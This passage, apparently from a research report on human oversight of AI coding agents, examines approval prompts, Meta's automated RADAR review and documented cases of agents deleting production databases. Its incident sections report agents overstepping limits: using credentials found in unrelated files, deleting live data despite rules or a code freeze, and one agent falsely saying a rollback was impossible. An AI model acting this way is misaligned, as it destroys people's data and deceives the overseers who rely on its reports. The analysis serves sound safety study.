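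The finding that developers pay more attention when a request is dangerous seems to conflict with the finding that 86% of Anthropic's testers approved one. People may overestimate their own vigilance, or the testers may have had less reason to be vigilant. Both findings could also be right, because a person can look harder at a request only after noticing that it is unusual, and someone clicking through a long series of similar prompts may not notice.

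### The study that would settle the question

A better study would follow developers on their own projects for several months. They would agree to receive occasional planted requests without knowing when. As in Anthropic's experiment, only the prompt's text would be false, so nothing dangerous would run. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output for the same purpose, because each error the supervisor misses is direct evidence of declining judgement.

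The planted requests would have to be rare. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often just to keep its operator alert, since the operator would stop trusting it. Frequent planted requests would also train the developers to look for them, so the study would measure more attention than developers pay in ordinary work.

The researchers would need three kinds of planted request. Some would be plainly dangerous, like those in the August experiment. Others would look harmless to anyone who didn't know the project, like a script that repeats refunds already made by phone. The rest would look alarming but be safe, to show how often people refuse things they should allow. An automatic reviewer would judge the same requests.

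An independent team would then assign developers at random to approve either every command or only a short list of high-risk ones. This would show whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions, which Yan's results give some reason to doubt. It would also provide data on real reviewers, which *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) calls for because it had to simulate a reviewer who gets tired. The team should also randomize when the planted request appears, so that a fall in detection after 50 prompts couldn't come from comparing different kinds of people. Half of the prompts could preview what a command would change, to test Wu and colleagues' hypothesis that previews improve decisions and not just confidence.

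Such a study is feasible. If 600 developers each received one planted request a month for six months, the researchers would collect 3,600 decisions. If about 3,000 of the requests were dangerous and the automatic reviewer missed 11% of those, only a person could have prevented the harm in about 330 cases.

Those cases matter most for the shop. In the August experiment, people caught 6 of 116, or about one in twenty. Having a developer approve the refund script would be well worth it if developers who knew their own project and answered only a few prompts a week caught half, but if they still caught one in twenty, the shop would be safer relying on the $500 daily limit.

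## Can code be merged safely without a person reading it?

A person reading a diff is more likely to find a problem than a person answering a permission prompt, because the reader can take as long as the code needs, run it and question the author. The poor results for prompts therefore don't settle whether human code review is worth keeping. Meta has made the largest attempt to do without it. Meta (2022) wrote that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception", but by May 2026 the company had merged more than 331,000 diffs through RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that lets low-risk changes skip human review.

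RADAR's results make it plausible that a company can safely merge routine changes without a person reading them. They don't show that automatic review is as good as human review, because Meta chose safer changes for automatic review.

### Why Meta automated some reviews

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that developers were producing code faster than their colleagues could read it. In one year, the number of significant lines per human-landed diff ("landed" means merged) rose by 105.9%. The number of diffs per developer per month rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for over 80% of that increase. If both figures apply to the same diffs, each developer was producing about 3.1 times as much code (2.059 × 1.51). The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting for review.

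In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a smaller software company from January 2024 to April 2026 and found similar pressure. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. The number of pull requests eventually reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

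People reviewed 89% of the company's pull requests before the increase and 68% by the end. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. A reviewer who leaves no comment may still have read the code carefully, but a company under this pressure may get hurried approvals if it insists on human review. The realistic alternative to a system like RADAR is those hurried approvals rather than an ideal reviewer's.

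### How a diff gets through RADAR

Suppose the online shop used RADAR, and an agent proposed deleting an unused discount function. The diff would have to pass six kinds of check, and if it failed any of them, it would go to a human reviewer.

1. RADAR identifies the source of the diff, which may be a person, a fixed program that makes one specified kind of edit, or an AI. One major source is RACER, a Meta coding agent that works from "runbooks", which are saved instructions for a type of task such as removing unused code.
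2. RADAR checks whether that source is eligible. Over the previous 60 days, a runbook must have caused no production incidents, had few reverts (merged changes that someone later undid) and few rejections by human reviewers, and merged enough diffs to judge it by.
3. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code covered by SOX (a US law on companies' financial reporting) and anything that requires additional reviews. Meta also keeps a list of banned runbooks.
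4. A model called the Diff Risk Score predicts how likely the diff is to cause an incident.
5. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must place every change in a safe category, such as formatting or the removal of unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single sign of risk, such as a logic error or a security hole, disqualifies the diff.
6. Automated validation, such as builds and tests, must give acceptable results.

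The risk score is older than RADAR. Meta originally used it during code freezes, periods such as holidays when the company blocks most changes, to pick out diffs that were safe enough to merge anyway. Meta (2025) reported that the score had helped to end major freezes. RADAR's default limits depend on who or what wrote the diff:

| Source of the diff | Which diffs can pass on risk score | Does an AI review each diff? |
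|---|---|---|
| A person | The lowest-risk 5% | Yes |
| An AI source without special approval | The lowest-risk 20% | Yes |
| An approved runbook with a strong safety record | The lowest-risk 50% | Yes |
| A fixed program that Meta has already vetted | Any; RADAR doesn't use the score | No |

The strictest limit applies to people, which makes sense because one person may fix a typo in the morning and redesign the login system in the afternoon. A runbook does the same sort of job repeatedly, so its past results help predict how its next diff will turn out. Parts of Meta can also set their own limits, and one has effectively turned off the risk score for diffs from bots.

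Adams and colleagues don't say how many merged diffs a runbook needs before Meta trusts it. If the number were 1,000, the true incident rate could still be about 0.3% even if none of those diffs had caused an incident. Meta allows some runbooks up to 2,000 diffs a day, and at that rate and volume a runbook would cause about six incidents daily. Meta can stop a runbook that causes an incident, but the 60-day record can't rule out a few incidents before it does.

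Diffs from bots wait for a set time before they merge, and a human reviewer can reject them during that time. This counts as human-on-the-loop supervision only if someone is watching the queue. For a person's diff, RADAR first checks whether the author can merge it immediately and have a colleague read it later. It then applies stricter checks to determine whether the later review can be skipped too. The author may have read every line, so skipping this review means skipping a second reader.

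### What Meta reported

RADAR reviewed 535,290 diffs, up to 25,000 in a day, and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that the merged diffs were reverted at one third the rate of other diffs and caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. They don't publish the number of reverts or incidents.

Both rates are based on all the diffs RADAR reviewed, not just those it merged. If every revert and incident came from a diff that RADAR merged, the rates among merged diffs would be about 1.6 times as high. The ratios would then be roughly one half for reverts and one thirty-first for incidents, so the differences would still be large.

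The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%" compared with human-reviewed diffs. This can't be right as written, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. DX's *what are code reviews even for* interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, which is a reduction of about 70%. Human-reviewed diffs may instead have taken 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction about 77%. Adams and colleagues give no times in hours, so a reader can't tell which is correct.

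The reported reduction in the median time that diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review was smaller, at 35%. Simple diffs probably close faster whoever reviews them, so RADAR may not account for all of either reduction.

### Why a low incident rate doesn't prove that the review is safer

Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with an example in which flagging 10% of diffs catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose a company merges 100,000 diffs and 100 of them cause incidents:

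| | Diffs | Incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 40 | 0.044% |

Because the score sorts diffs by risk, the unflagged diffs would have an incident rate 13.5 times lower than the flagged ones even if the same people reviewed both groups with the same care.

Suppose the company stops reading the unflagged diffs, and incidents from those diffs double from 40 to 80. Flagged diffs would still cause incidents at almost seven times the rate of unflagged ones, so the comparison would look reassuring even though the decision had caused 40 extra incidents.

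RADAR's ratio of one fiftieth is more extreme than this, and the risk score may not account for all of it. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, tested earlier versions of the score on Meta's past incidents. With the best version, the riskiest half of diffs included about 89% of the incidents, so the rate in the safer half was about one eighth of the rate in the riskier half. RADAR's other checks also select safe changes. For example, its AI reviewer accepts comments, and Abreu and colleagues point out that a diff that only adds comments can never cause an incident.

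A good enough risk score can produce a larger gap than Meta's even when it has no effect on how changes are reviewed. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a model built for Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, where about 5% of code changes have historically caused incidents. In a test on past changes, whose review the model had not affected, 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky, and it flagged 78.8% of all the risky ones. If 5% of the changes in that test were risky, about 1.1% of the unflagged changes were, so flagged changes were about 84 times as likely to be risky as unflagged ones.

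The diffs that RADAR is compared with also become riskier on average as RADAR takes more of the safe ones, so RADAR's relative incident rate can improve even if its own diffs get no safer.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign diffs to RADAR at random and that unmeasured differences could affect the results. They add that engineers may fix a fault without recording an incident, undo a harmless change as a precaution, or blame the wrong diff when several merge close together.

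Two other gaps make the results harder to interpret. Meta relaxed a risk limit from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%, and the paper concludes that this did not reduce safety. But it reports only overall ratios, not separate incident rates from before and after the change. It also doesn't separate AI-written diffs from diffs produced by fixed programs, which the AI reviewer doesn't check. If fixed programs produced many of the 331,720 merged diffs, the results are weaker evidence about AI-written code than they seem.

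According to a footnote, experts examined every incident and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This probably means the experts judged that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. If so, the footnote may be better evidence than the ratios, because it addresses what human review would have added for these particular diffs. However, the experts were judging in hindsight, and the footnote doesn't cover reverts.

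### What human reviewers find

If people rarely find serious faults by reading code, a company loses little by merging it unread. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that coding agents have made human review redundant. It cites earlier research at Microsoft that found reviewers seldom catch deep errors in a program's logic, and argues that an agent can check a change against the whole project and its tests without getting tired. The paper has no new data, though, and Monperrus would still have people approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. This approach is closer to RADAR than to StrongDM's ban on human review.

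*Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites a study in which 75% of the defects found in code review made the software harder to change later but didn't affect its behavior. This supports Monperrus's point about bugs, but it is also a problem for Meta's evaluation. A confusing function may cause no incident and prompt no revert, so RADAR's two safety measures would miss much of what a human reader usually contributes.

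The same paper reports that reviewers pay less attention to files that come late in a change and are less effective on larger changes. Since Meta's diffs had doubled in size, human review there may have been getting worse while RADAR was expanding.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, provide the best comparison of what people and AI reviewers find. They searched the history of 98 open-source projects for bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, then traced each bug to the pull request that contained it. For 500 of the bugs, a human reviewer had noticed the problem before the merge. For the other 500, people found it only afterwards. Yang and colleagues gave AI reviewers the original pull requests without saying that there was a bug, and counted a success if one of the reviewer's top five comments identified it. The best reviewer, which used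 Claude Opus 5, had these results (the counts follow from the percentages they report):

| | AI found it | AI missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found it before the merge | 398 | 102 | 500 |
| People found it only after the merge | 321 | 179 | 500 |
| Total | 719 | 281 | 1,000 |

The AI reviewer found nearly two thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, so a project that relies only on human review is missing many bugs. But replacing people with this reviewer would have let through 102 of the bugs that people had caught, about a fifth. Using both would have caught 821 of the 1,000 bugs.

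Yang and colleagues chose equal numbers for the two groups, so these figures don't show that people catch half of all bugs. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, and it doesn't count false alarms.

Combining human and AI review may also help less than expected. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers worked with AI-written reviews. The reviews drew their attention to a larger number of minor problems, but the developers didn't find a larger number of serious ones or finish sooner.

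The best result for AI reviewers rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026, so even these figures may already be too low. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on code from two large private projects, where recognising a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. The reviewers also did worse on large changes. Favouring small, familiar tasks, as RADAR does, therefore makes sense for AI reviewers as well as human ones.

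### How much agent-written code people leave unread

Many projects already merge agents' code without a recorded human review, and most have nothing like RADAR to choose which changes are safe. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely:

- *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the average open-source project merged 34.5% of its agent-written pull requests with no human review, compared with 30.5% of those written by people.
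- *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) looked at projects that receive both kinds. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but most of those reviews came only from other AI agents. A person took part in the review of about 30% of the total.
- *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) counted agent-written pull requests that merged without a comment or review from anyone else. The share was 79% in one large collection and 49% in another.

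Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a reviewer. If a developer asks an agent for a fix, reads the result and merges it, they have reviewed the agent's work if the agent is considered the author, but approved their own if the agent is considered only a tool. People can also read code without leaving a comment, so the lack of a review record doesn't prove that nobody read it.

A few busy contributors may also distort average review rates. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research and development. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after the analysis adjusted for how much each contributor submitted.

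Some of the unread changes are risky. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* studied agents' pull requests that changed both a program and the system that deploys it. Half of those merged without comment were merged within about 26 minutes in one collection and 31 minutes in the other. RADAR's results can't justify merging these changes this way, because the projects didn't run RADAR's checks on them.

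### Whether less review leads to more faults

At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review fell by 21 percentage points without an obvious decline in quality. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature.

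This makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but it could miss a smaller effect. Suppose 2% of pull requests normally end in a revert, and leaving one unread doubles the chance of a revert. If an extra 21% go unread, the overall rate rises only to about 2.4%, and other changes at the company could easily hide that increase. One possible warning sign was that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones.

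A different problem with studies of individual pull requests is that reviewers pay more attention to difficult changes. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) tracked 6,774 merged pull requests from five coding agents in popular open-source projects. Among pull requests from the same period, 3.68% of those written by agents needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of those written by people. Within the same projects, an agent's pull request was about 1.6 times as likely as a person's to need one.

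Takerngsaksiri and colleagues then asked whether the amount of review made a difference. Across all the projects, agents' pull requests that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. When they compared pull requests within the same project and allowed for the number of files, the result reversed. A pull request with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. Reviewers probably had more to say about changes that already had problems, so review presumably didn't cause the faults. The study can't separate this effect from any benefit of the reviewers' comments.

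Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged pull requests for 90 days and found that revert rates differed widely between agents. The rate was 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex, 12.5% for GitHub Copilot and 14.5% for Devin, another commercial coding agent, compared with 11.5% for people. Codex also had the least recorded review, with review records for only 5.4% of its pull requests, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's. People may have given Codex easier jobs, so these figures don't show that review makes code worse.

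The results also depend on the measure used. Kraishan searched for messages about reverts on the file that each pull request had changed most, so the count may include reverts of someone else's work on that file. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked whether each later fix repaired the original change. Although both studies used the same public collection of pull requests, Codex had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's study and the highest rate of confirmed fixes among the five agents in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study.

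### Which changes the evidence covers

The strongest case for merging code unread comes from Meta and covers small, repetitive changes, such as deleting unused functions, tidying formatting and adding logging. Meta has extensive automated tests, releases changes gradually and has engineers who watch for problems afterwards. The online shop could reasonably merge the deletion of its unused discount function unread if it has decent tests and can restore the old version quickly.

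The delivery-fee fix is different because it changes what customers pay. RADAR's AI reviewer checks that a bot's diff doesn't alter business logic that needs human judgement, so this fix would probably go to a person. Meta's results also provide no direct evidence about the financial systems and open-source code that RADAR excludes. New features and redesigns are unlikely to fit RADAR's safe categories.

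The studies of public pull requests cover a wider range of changes, but the studies by Kraishan and by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues include no code from after July 2025. Today's agents may make fewer mistakes, or people may trust them with harder work. Neither study follows a change for more than 90 days, which is too short to find many security holes or to learn whether the code has become hard to maintain.

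### What a randomized comparison would need

Meta has shown that a company can run a randomized experiment on code review. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues took 15,794 diffs from the riskiest 5% and randomly gave about half of them an extra recommended reviewer and a warning before the merge. Those diffs received 6% more comments, and developers abandoned 13% more of them. The share whose final version fell below the high-risk limit rose by 9.6%, while processing time rose by less than 0.5%.

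This suggests that extra attention changes what authors do. But Paraspatki and colleagues didn't measure incidents or reverts, and a lower risk score is only a model's prediction. Their experiment also added human review to dangerous diffs, whereas RADAR removes it from safe ones.

Meta could test RADAR by taking diffs that had passed every check and randomly choosing half for human review before merging, while the other half merged unread. Because the choice would be random, a difference in later faults between the two groups would be evidence of what human review contributed.

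Incidents are so rare that the experiment would have to be very large. Suppose one in 10,000 of these diffs causes an incident with human review, and two in 10,000 do without it. Meta would need about 235,000 diffs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about a month of approved diffs at RADAR's busiest rate. At five minutes per diff, reviewing the human-reviewed group would take nearly 20,000 hours. Reverts are more common, so about 21,000 diffs in each group would be enough to detect a rise in the revert rate from 2% to 2.4%.

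Meta would also have to make sure that the human reviewers read the code. It already measures "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spend looking at a diff, to detect rubber-stamping. Engineers who judge the cause of an incident shouldn't know which group the diff was in. Someone should also revisit a sample of the code after a year to see how hard it is to change, since human review may contribute most to keeping code easy to change.

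Randomly assigning individual diffs to the two groups could make the result less clear, because the same people review diffs in both groups and one merged change can break another. Meta could instead randomize whole teams or sections of the codebase, but it would then need even more diffs.

Comparing diffs on either side of the 50% limit would take less work, because it needs no new experiment. In runbooks with that limit, a diff just inside it can merge unread, while one just outside it goes to a person. The two should be almost equally risky, so comparing how often they are later reverted would show the effect of human review more clearly than comparing all of RADAR's diffs with all the others. The result would apply only to diffs near the limit, but those are the ones that matter when Meta considers raising it.

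The online shop couldn't run the full experiment, because if it merged 20 changes a week, it would take about 450 years to collect enough to compare incidents. It could instead have a colleague read a random sample of the changes that its AI reviewer has approved. If the colleague finds a serious fault, the shop could stop merging changes of that type without a person reading them.

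## Can an agent's mistakes be undone in practice?

A team can let an agent do more without approval if the team can reliably undo the results. Coding agents deleted live databases at three organisations, and all three recovered the data from copies that the agent couldn't reach. Two individual developers had no such copy, or only part of one, and permanently lost some of their work.

### PocketOS: a test task that deleted live data

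PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April.

The company's founder, Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent found that a credential didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or storage disk, at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. To do that it needed a token, a key that lets a program give Railway commands, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also gave access to everything else in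 the account.

One request deleted both the volume holding the live database and the regular backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway didn't require confirmation.

Nobody had approved the command. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands and recommended human approval for sensitive ones, though Crane doesn't say which approval settings were on. The agent also had written rules against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but a written rule can't stop a command if the model doesn't follow it.

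The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Accounts based only on that post leave out the recovery. Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. Both companies confirmed this to ABC News (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*), and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had restored it "apparently in full".

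Little or no data therefore seems to have been permanently lost, although neither company has published a count of the records. PocketOS had put its customers back to work on the three-month-old copy, and neither account explains how it combined any bookings made on that copy with the recovered data.

### What Crane and Railway disagree about

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over an account and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway didn't make it obvious which kind to choose and that the easiest choice gave too much access.

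Abdelwahab describes project tokens as limiting which projects and environments a program can reach, but not which actions it can take there. So even if PocketOS had limited the token to the live site to manage its web addresses, the agent might still have been able to delete the live volume. Tokens that also limit the type of action, which Crane demands, would address this.

Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane says Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and quotes a warning in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Either way, PocketOS couldn't restore the data without Railway's help. The repair took half an hour, but PocketOS took more than 30 hours to get that help, so Waghmare and Sufi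 would class such a deletion as hard to recover.

When a customer deleted a volume on Railway's website, the company already waited 48 hours before erasing it, but the older route that the agent used had no delay. Railway has since added the delay to all deletions, including those of backups, and now advises customers to give each token the smallest scope that works.

### Kiro and the second approval that nobody required

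In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption to a service that shows customers their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Two checks could have stopped the incident. Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, according to Amazon. Engineers also normally need a second person's approval for such changes, but those involved did not need it in this case. Employees told the Financial Times that AI tools received the same permissions as the person using them, and Amazon said this engineer's permissions were broader than expected.

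Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer enquiries. It called the interruption brief but didn't give a duration.

These accounts of the December incident conflict less than the argument suggests. Misconfigured permissions explain how the agent could delete the environment but not why it chose to, and Amazon's statement doesn't address the report that it made that choice. An engineer with the same permissions could have made the same mistake, but neither side gives evidence of how likely that was. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for production access, which suggests it also saw the missing second approval as part of the problem.

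The dispute over a second outage is harder to resolve. Employees told the Financial Times that another Amazon AI tool had caused this outage, which happened earlier. Amazon told the newspaper that both incidents were user error and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later stated that the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false". Both replies could be true if the incident happened elsewhere in Amazon, but Amazon didn't say so in the later statement.

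Neither side reports any lost data in December. The damage was reversible and limited in scope by Amazon's standards, but the interruption still lasted 13 hours.

### Did Amazon introduce a new sign-off rule?

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week, one of which stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises the reporting. According to the Financial Times, an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but the phrase had been removed by the time staff met to discuss the incidents.

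The Financial Times's *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* cited a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, in reporting that junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior colleague's approval for any AI-assisted change. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, and said the newspaper had corrected some of its initial claims.

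The reported sentence could describe a rule that already existed, in which case Amazon could truthfully deny introducing a new one. But in documents obtained by CNBC, Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. That suggests some extra checking, whether or not a senior engineer had to approve the changes. It is unclear from the public evidence what engineers now have to do.

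Amazon also said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, so a person was making the decisions. Approval from a second engineer would have helped only if that engineer knew the page was out of date.

### Replit and DataTalks.Club

In July 2025, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission, but the agent had credentials for the live database and deleted it. According to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026), the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback restored the data. People shouldn't rely on the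 agent that caused the damage to tell them whether they can repair it.

DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data, had a similar accident in February 2026. Claude Code was helping to move the community's systems and ran the "destroy" command in Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems using a saved record of what exists. The record was out of date, so the command deleted the live database and its automatic backups. AWS's support team restored the data a day later from an internal copy.

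Kaya and colleagues point out that in these two cases and at PocketOS, instructions didn't stop the agent, and something it couldn't access saved the data. At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the customer couldn't access the copy either, so recovery depended on the provider.

### Two losses that nobody fully repaired

In July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands to fix problems. According to the Russian news site SecurityLab, which retold the developer's Reddit post, the agent ran a Prisma command called "migrate diff". The command uses a "shadow database", which Prisma empties and rebuilds, and the agent had given it the address of the live database instead.

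The command reset all 22 tables, including users and reviews. Two tables disappeared completely because the outdated files Prisma used to rebuild the database didn't include them. Backups and other sources restored most of the information, but the developer had to rebuild parts of the site. The same day, Prisma announced that version 8 has no reset command and no shadow database (Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*). This removes the cause of that accident, but an agent with full access can still delete tables in other ways.

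The evidence for the September 2026 loss is weaker. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says Claude Code "allegedly" deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, which relies on TechRadar, says the agent was rebuilding a test environment when it mistook junctions in the test folder for ordinary folders and deleted the live files they led to. Junctions are Windows pointers to folders elsewhere on the computer.

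It also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that the developer couldn't recover the file history. The only copy of that history was on the same machine as the files, so version control did not make the work reversible.

### Would a prompt, a narrower credential or a delay have helped?

Most of these tasks looked fairly safe, but the agent had access to much more than it needed, so grading the task alone would have underestimated the risk. The table assesses three possible safeguards, based on each report's description.

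| Incident | Approval prompt | Narrower credential | Delayed delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Perhaps; the request included the word "delete" but identified the volume only by a code | Yes, if it excluded deletion or the live system | Yes, if someone noticed within 48 hours |
| Kiro | Perhaps, if the system had enforced the second approval | Yes, by Amazon's own explanation | Perhaps, if engineers could switch back to the old environment |
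| Replit | Yes, if the agent had to wait and the founder read the request | Yes, if it reached only a test database | Replit's rollback had much the same effect |
| DataTalks.Club | Perhaps; "destroy" is a clear warning, but the reader also had to know that the record was out of date | Yes, if it couldn't delete the live database | Yes, if the delay also covered the backups |
| July 2026 database | Doubtful; "migrate diff" sounds like a harmless comparison | Yes, if it could only read live data | Only if it covered emptied tables as well as deleted databases |
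| September 2026 files | Doubtful; the developer would have expected the agent to clear a test folder | Yes, if the limit applied to the folders the junctions led to | Yes, if the files had stayed recoverable for a while |

A narrower credential seems the most dependable of the three because it would have worked even if nobody was paying attention. But every credential the agent can find has to be narrow, including those in unrelated files. A delay also helps, but the service stays down until someone notices and reverses the deletion.

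Approval prompts are least effective when a command's text doesn't show that it is dangerous. The agent may be mistaken about what it is deleting, and the person reading its request is likely to make the same mistake.

Delaying deletions does not help when an agent leaks data. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) mentions coding agents that used employees' accounts to post internal screenshots to public repositories.

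### Experiments with the same safeguards

Kaya and colleagues tested some of these safeguards by giving small AI models tasks in a simulated shop's databases. The database systems differed more in how much damage the team could undo than in how much the models' mistakes destroyed. Apache Cassandra saves a copy before it empties or deletes a table, and none of its 432 trials ended in permanent loss of protected records. On MySQL and SQLite, 15% of trials ended in such a loss. The MySQL figure is probably too high, because the team had switched off a log that might have helped with recovery.

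In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss, the only thing lost was a backup of the orders table, stored beside the data. One task told the agents to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the list omitted the backup. In another, agents deleted the backup to free up space.

In a separate test without AI, Kaya and colleagues ran a predetermined set of mistakes on four database systems. The vendors' minimum recommended backup arrangements restored every protected record that was lost.

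The vendors' recommended permissions were less effective. They generally stopped agents from deleting whole tables but still let them delete individual records, which applications often need to do. On PostgreSQL, MySQL and some other databases, they barely changed the loss of original records. Even with a properly restricted credential, the shop's agent could therefore delete every order one record at a time.

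Kaya and colleagues had also hidden an administrator's password in one of the tables. Agents used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request, but one model used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it. The models were much smaller than the ones companies normally use for coding, so these rates may not apply to larger models, but the PocketOS agent used the token in much the same way.

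Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline as 108 scenarios, nearly all paired with a version that lacked the suspected cause. Five recent models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions when the cause was present and in at most 1% when it wasn't. In the Replit scenario, for example, running the software tests erased records because the tests used the live database. The models did this in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the records stayed intact in all 15 sessions.

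Repeating the rule in the user's message did little in the test versions where models failed most often, and models still caused harm in 67% to 80% of sessions. A warning after each tool result that described the danger and its consequence cut harm to 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but one of the other models still caused harm in 62%. Such a warning would help at the shop only if somebody already knew that the tests used the live database, and that person could give the tests a separate database instead.

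Requiring confirmation prevented all harm in 135 sessions. However, the "user" was a program that approved only what the task had asked for, so the result shows what perfect approval could do, without fatigue or habitual clicks on "yes". One model also completed a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27, or 26%) than without any safeguard (94 of 234, or 40%).

Coding products may now avoid some of the best-known mistakes. Wang and colleagues ran Codex and Claude Code through recreations of ten incidents with approval prompts turned off. In nine of them, neither product caused harm in any of its 27 sessions. In the Replit case, both asked for permission because of the code freeze. With so few sessions, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be about 11%.

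Both products failed every time in the tenth case, where the agent had to copy photos and then delete the originals. Some of the files were empty placeholders for photos stored online. The copies passed the user's own check, so nothing seemed wrong until the photos were gone. A person asked to approve the deletion would probably have relied on the same check.

### What incident reports can't show

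In larger collections too, these accidents usually happen without an attacker. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 547 confirmed failures reported on GitHub and found that the most serious arose during ordinary tasks. Of the 72 incidents in Wang and colleagues' collection that harmed someone outside a test, 62 involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm (32 cases), and the most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23) and having powerful permissions that nothing checked (21).

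The broadest collection is the Agent Incident Registry, with 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and September 2026 (Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*). It includes 92 safety failures with no attacker, of which 87 caused real harm. At first sight, it also offers strong support for human approval. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, 8% of those with an approval step involved real harm, compared with 54% of those where the agent was fully autonomous. Separating the records by type shows why that comparison is misleading:

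| Type of record | Harm with an approval step | Harm with full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents without an attacker | 1 of 1 | 13 of 16 |
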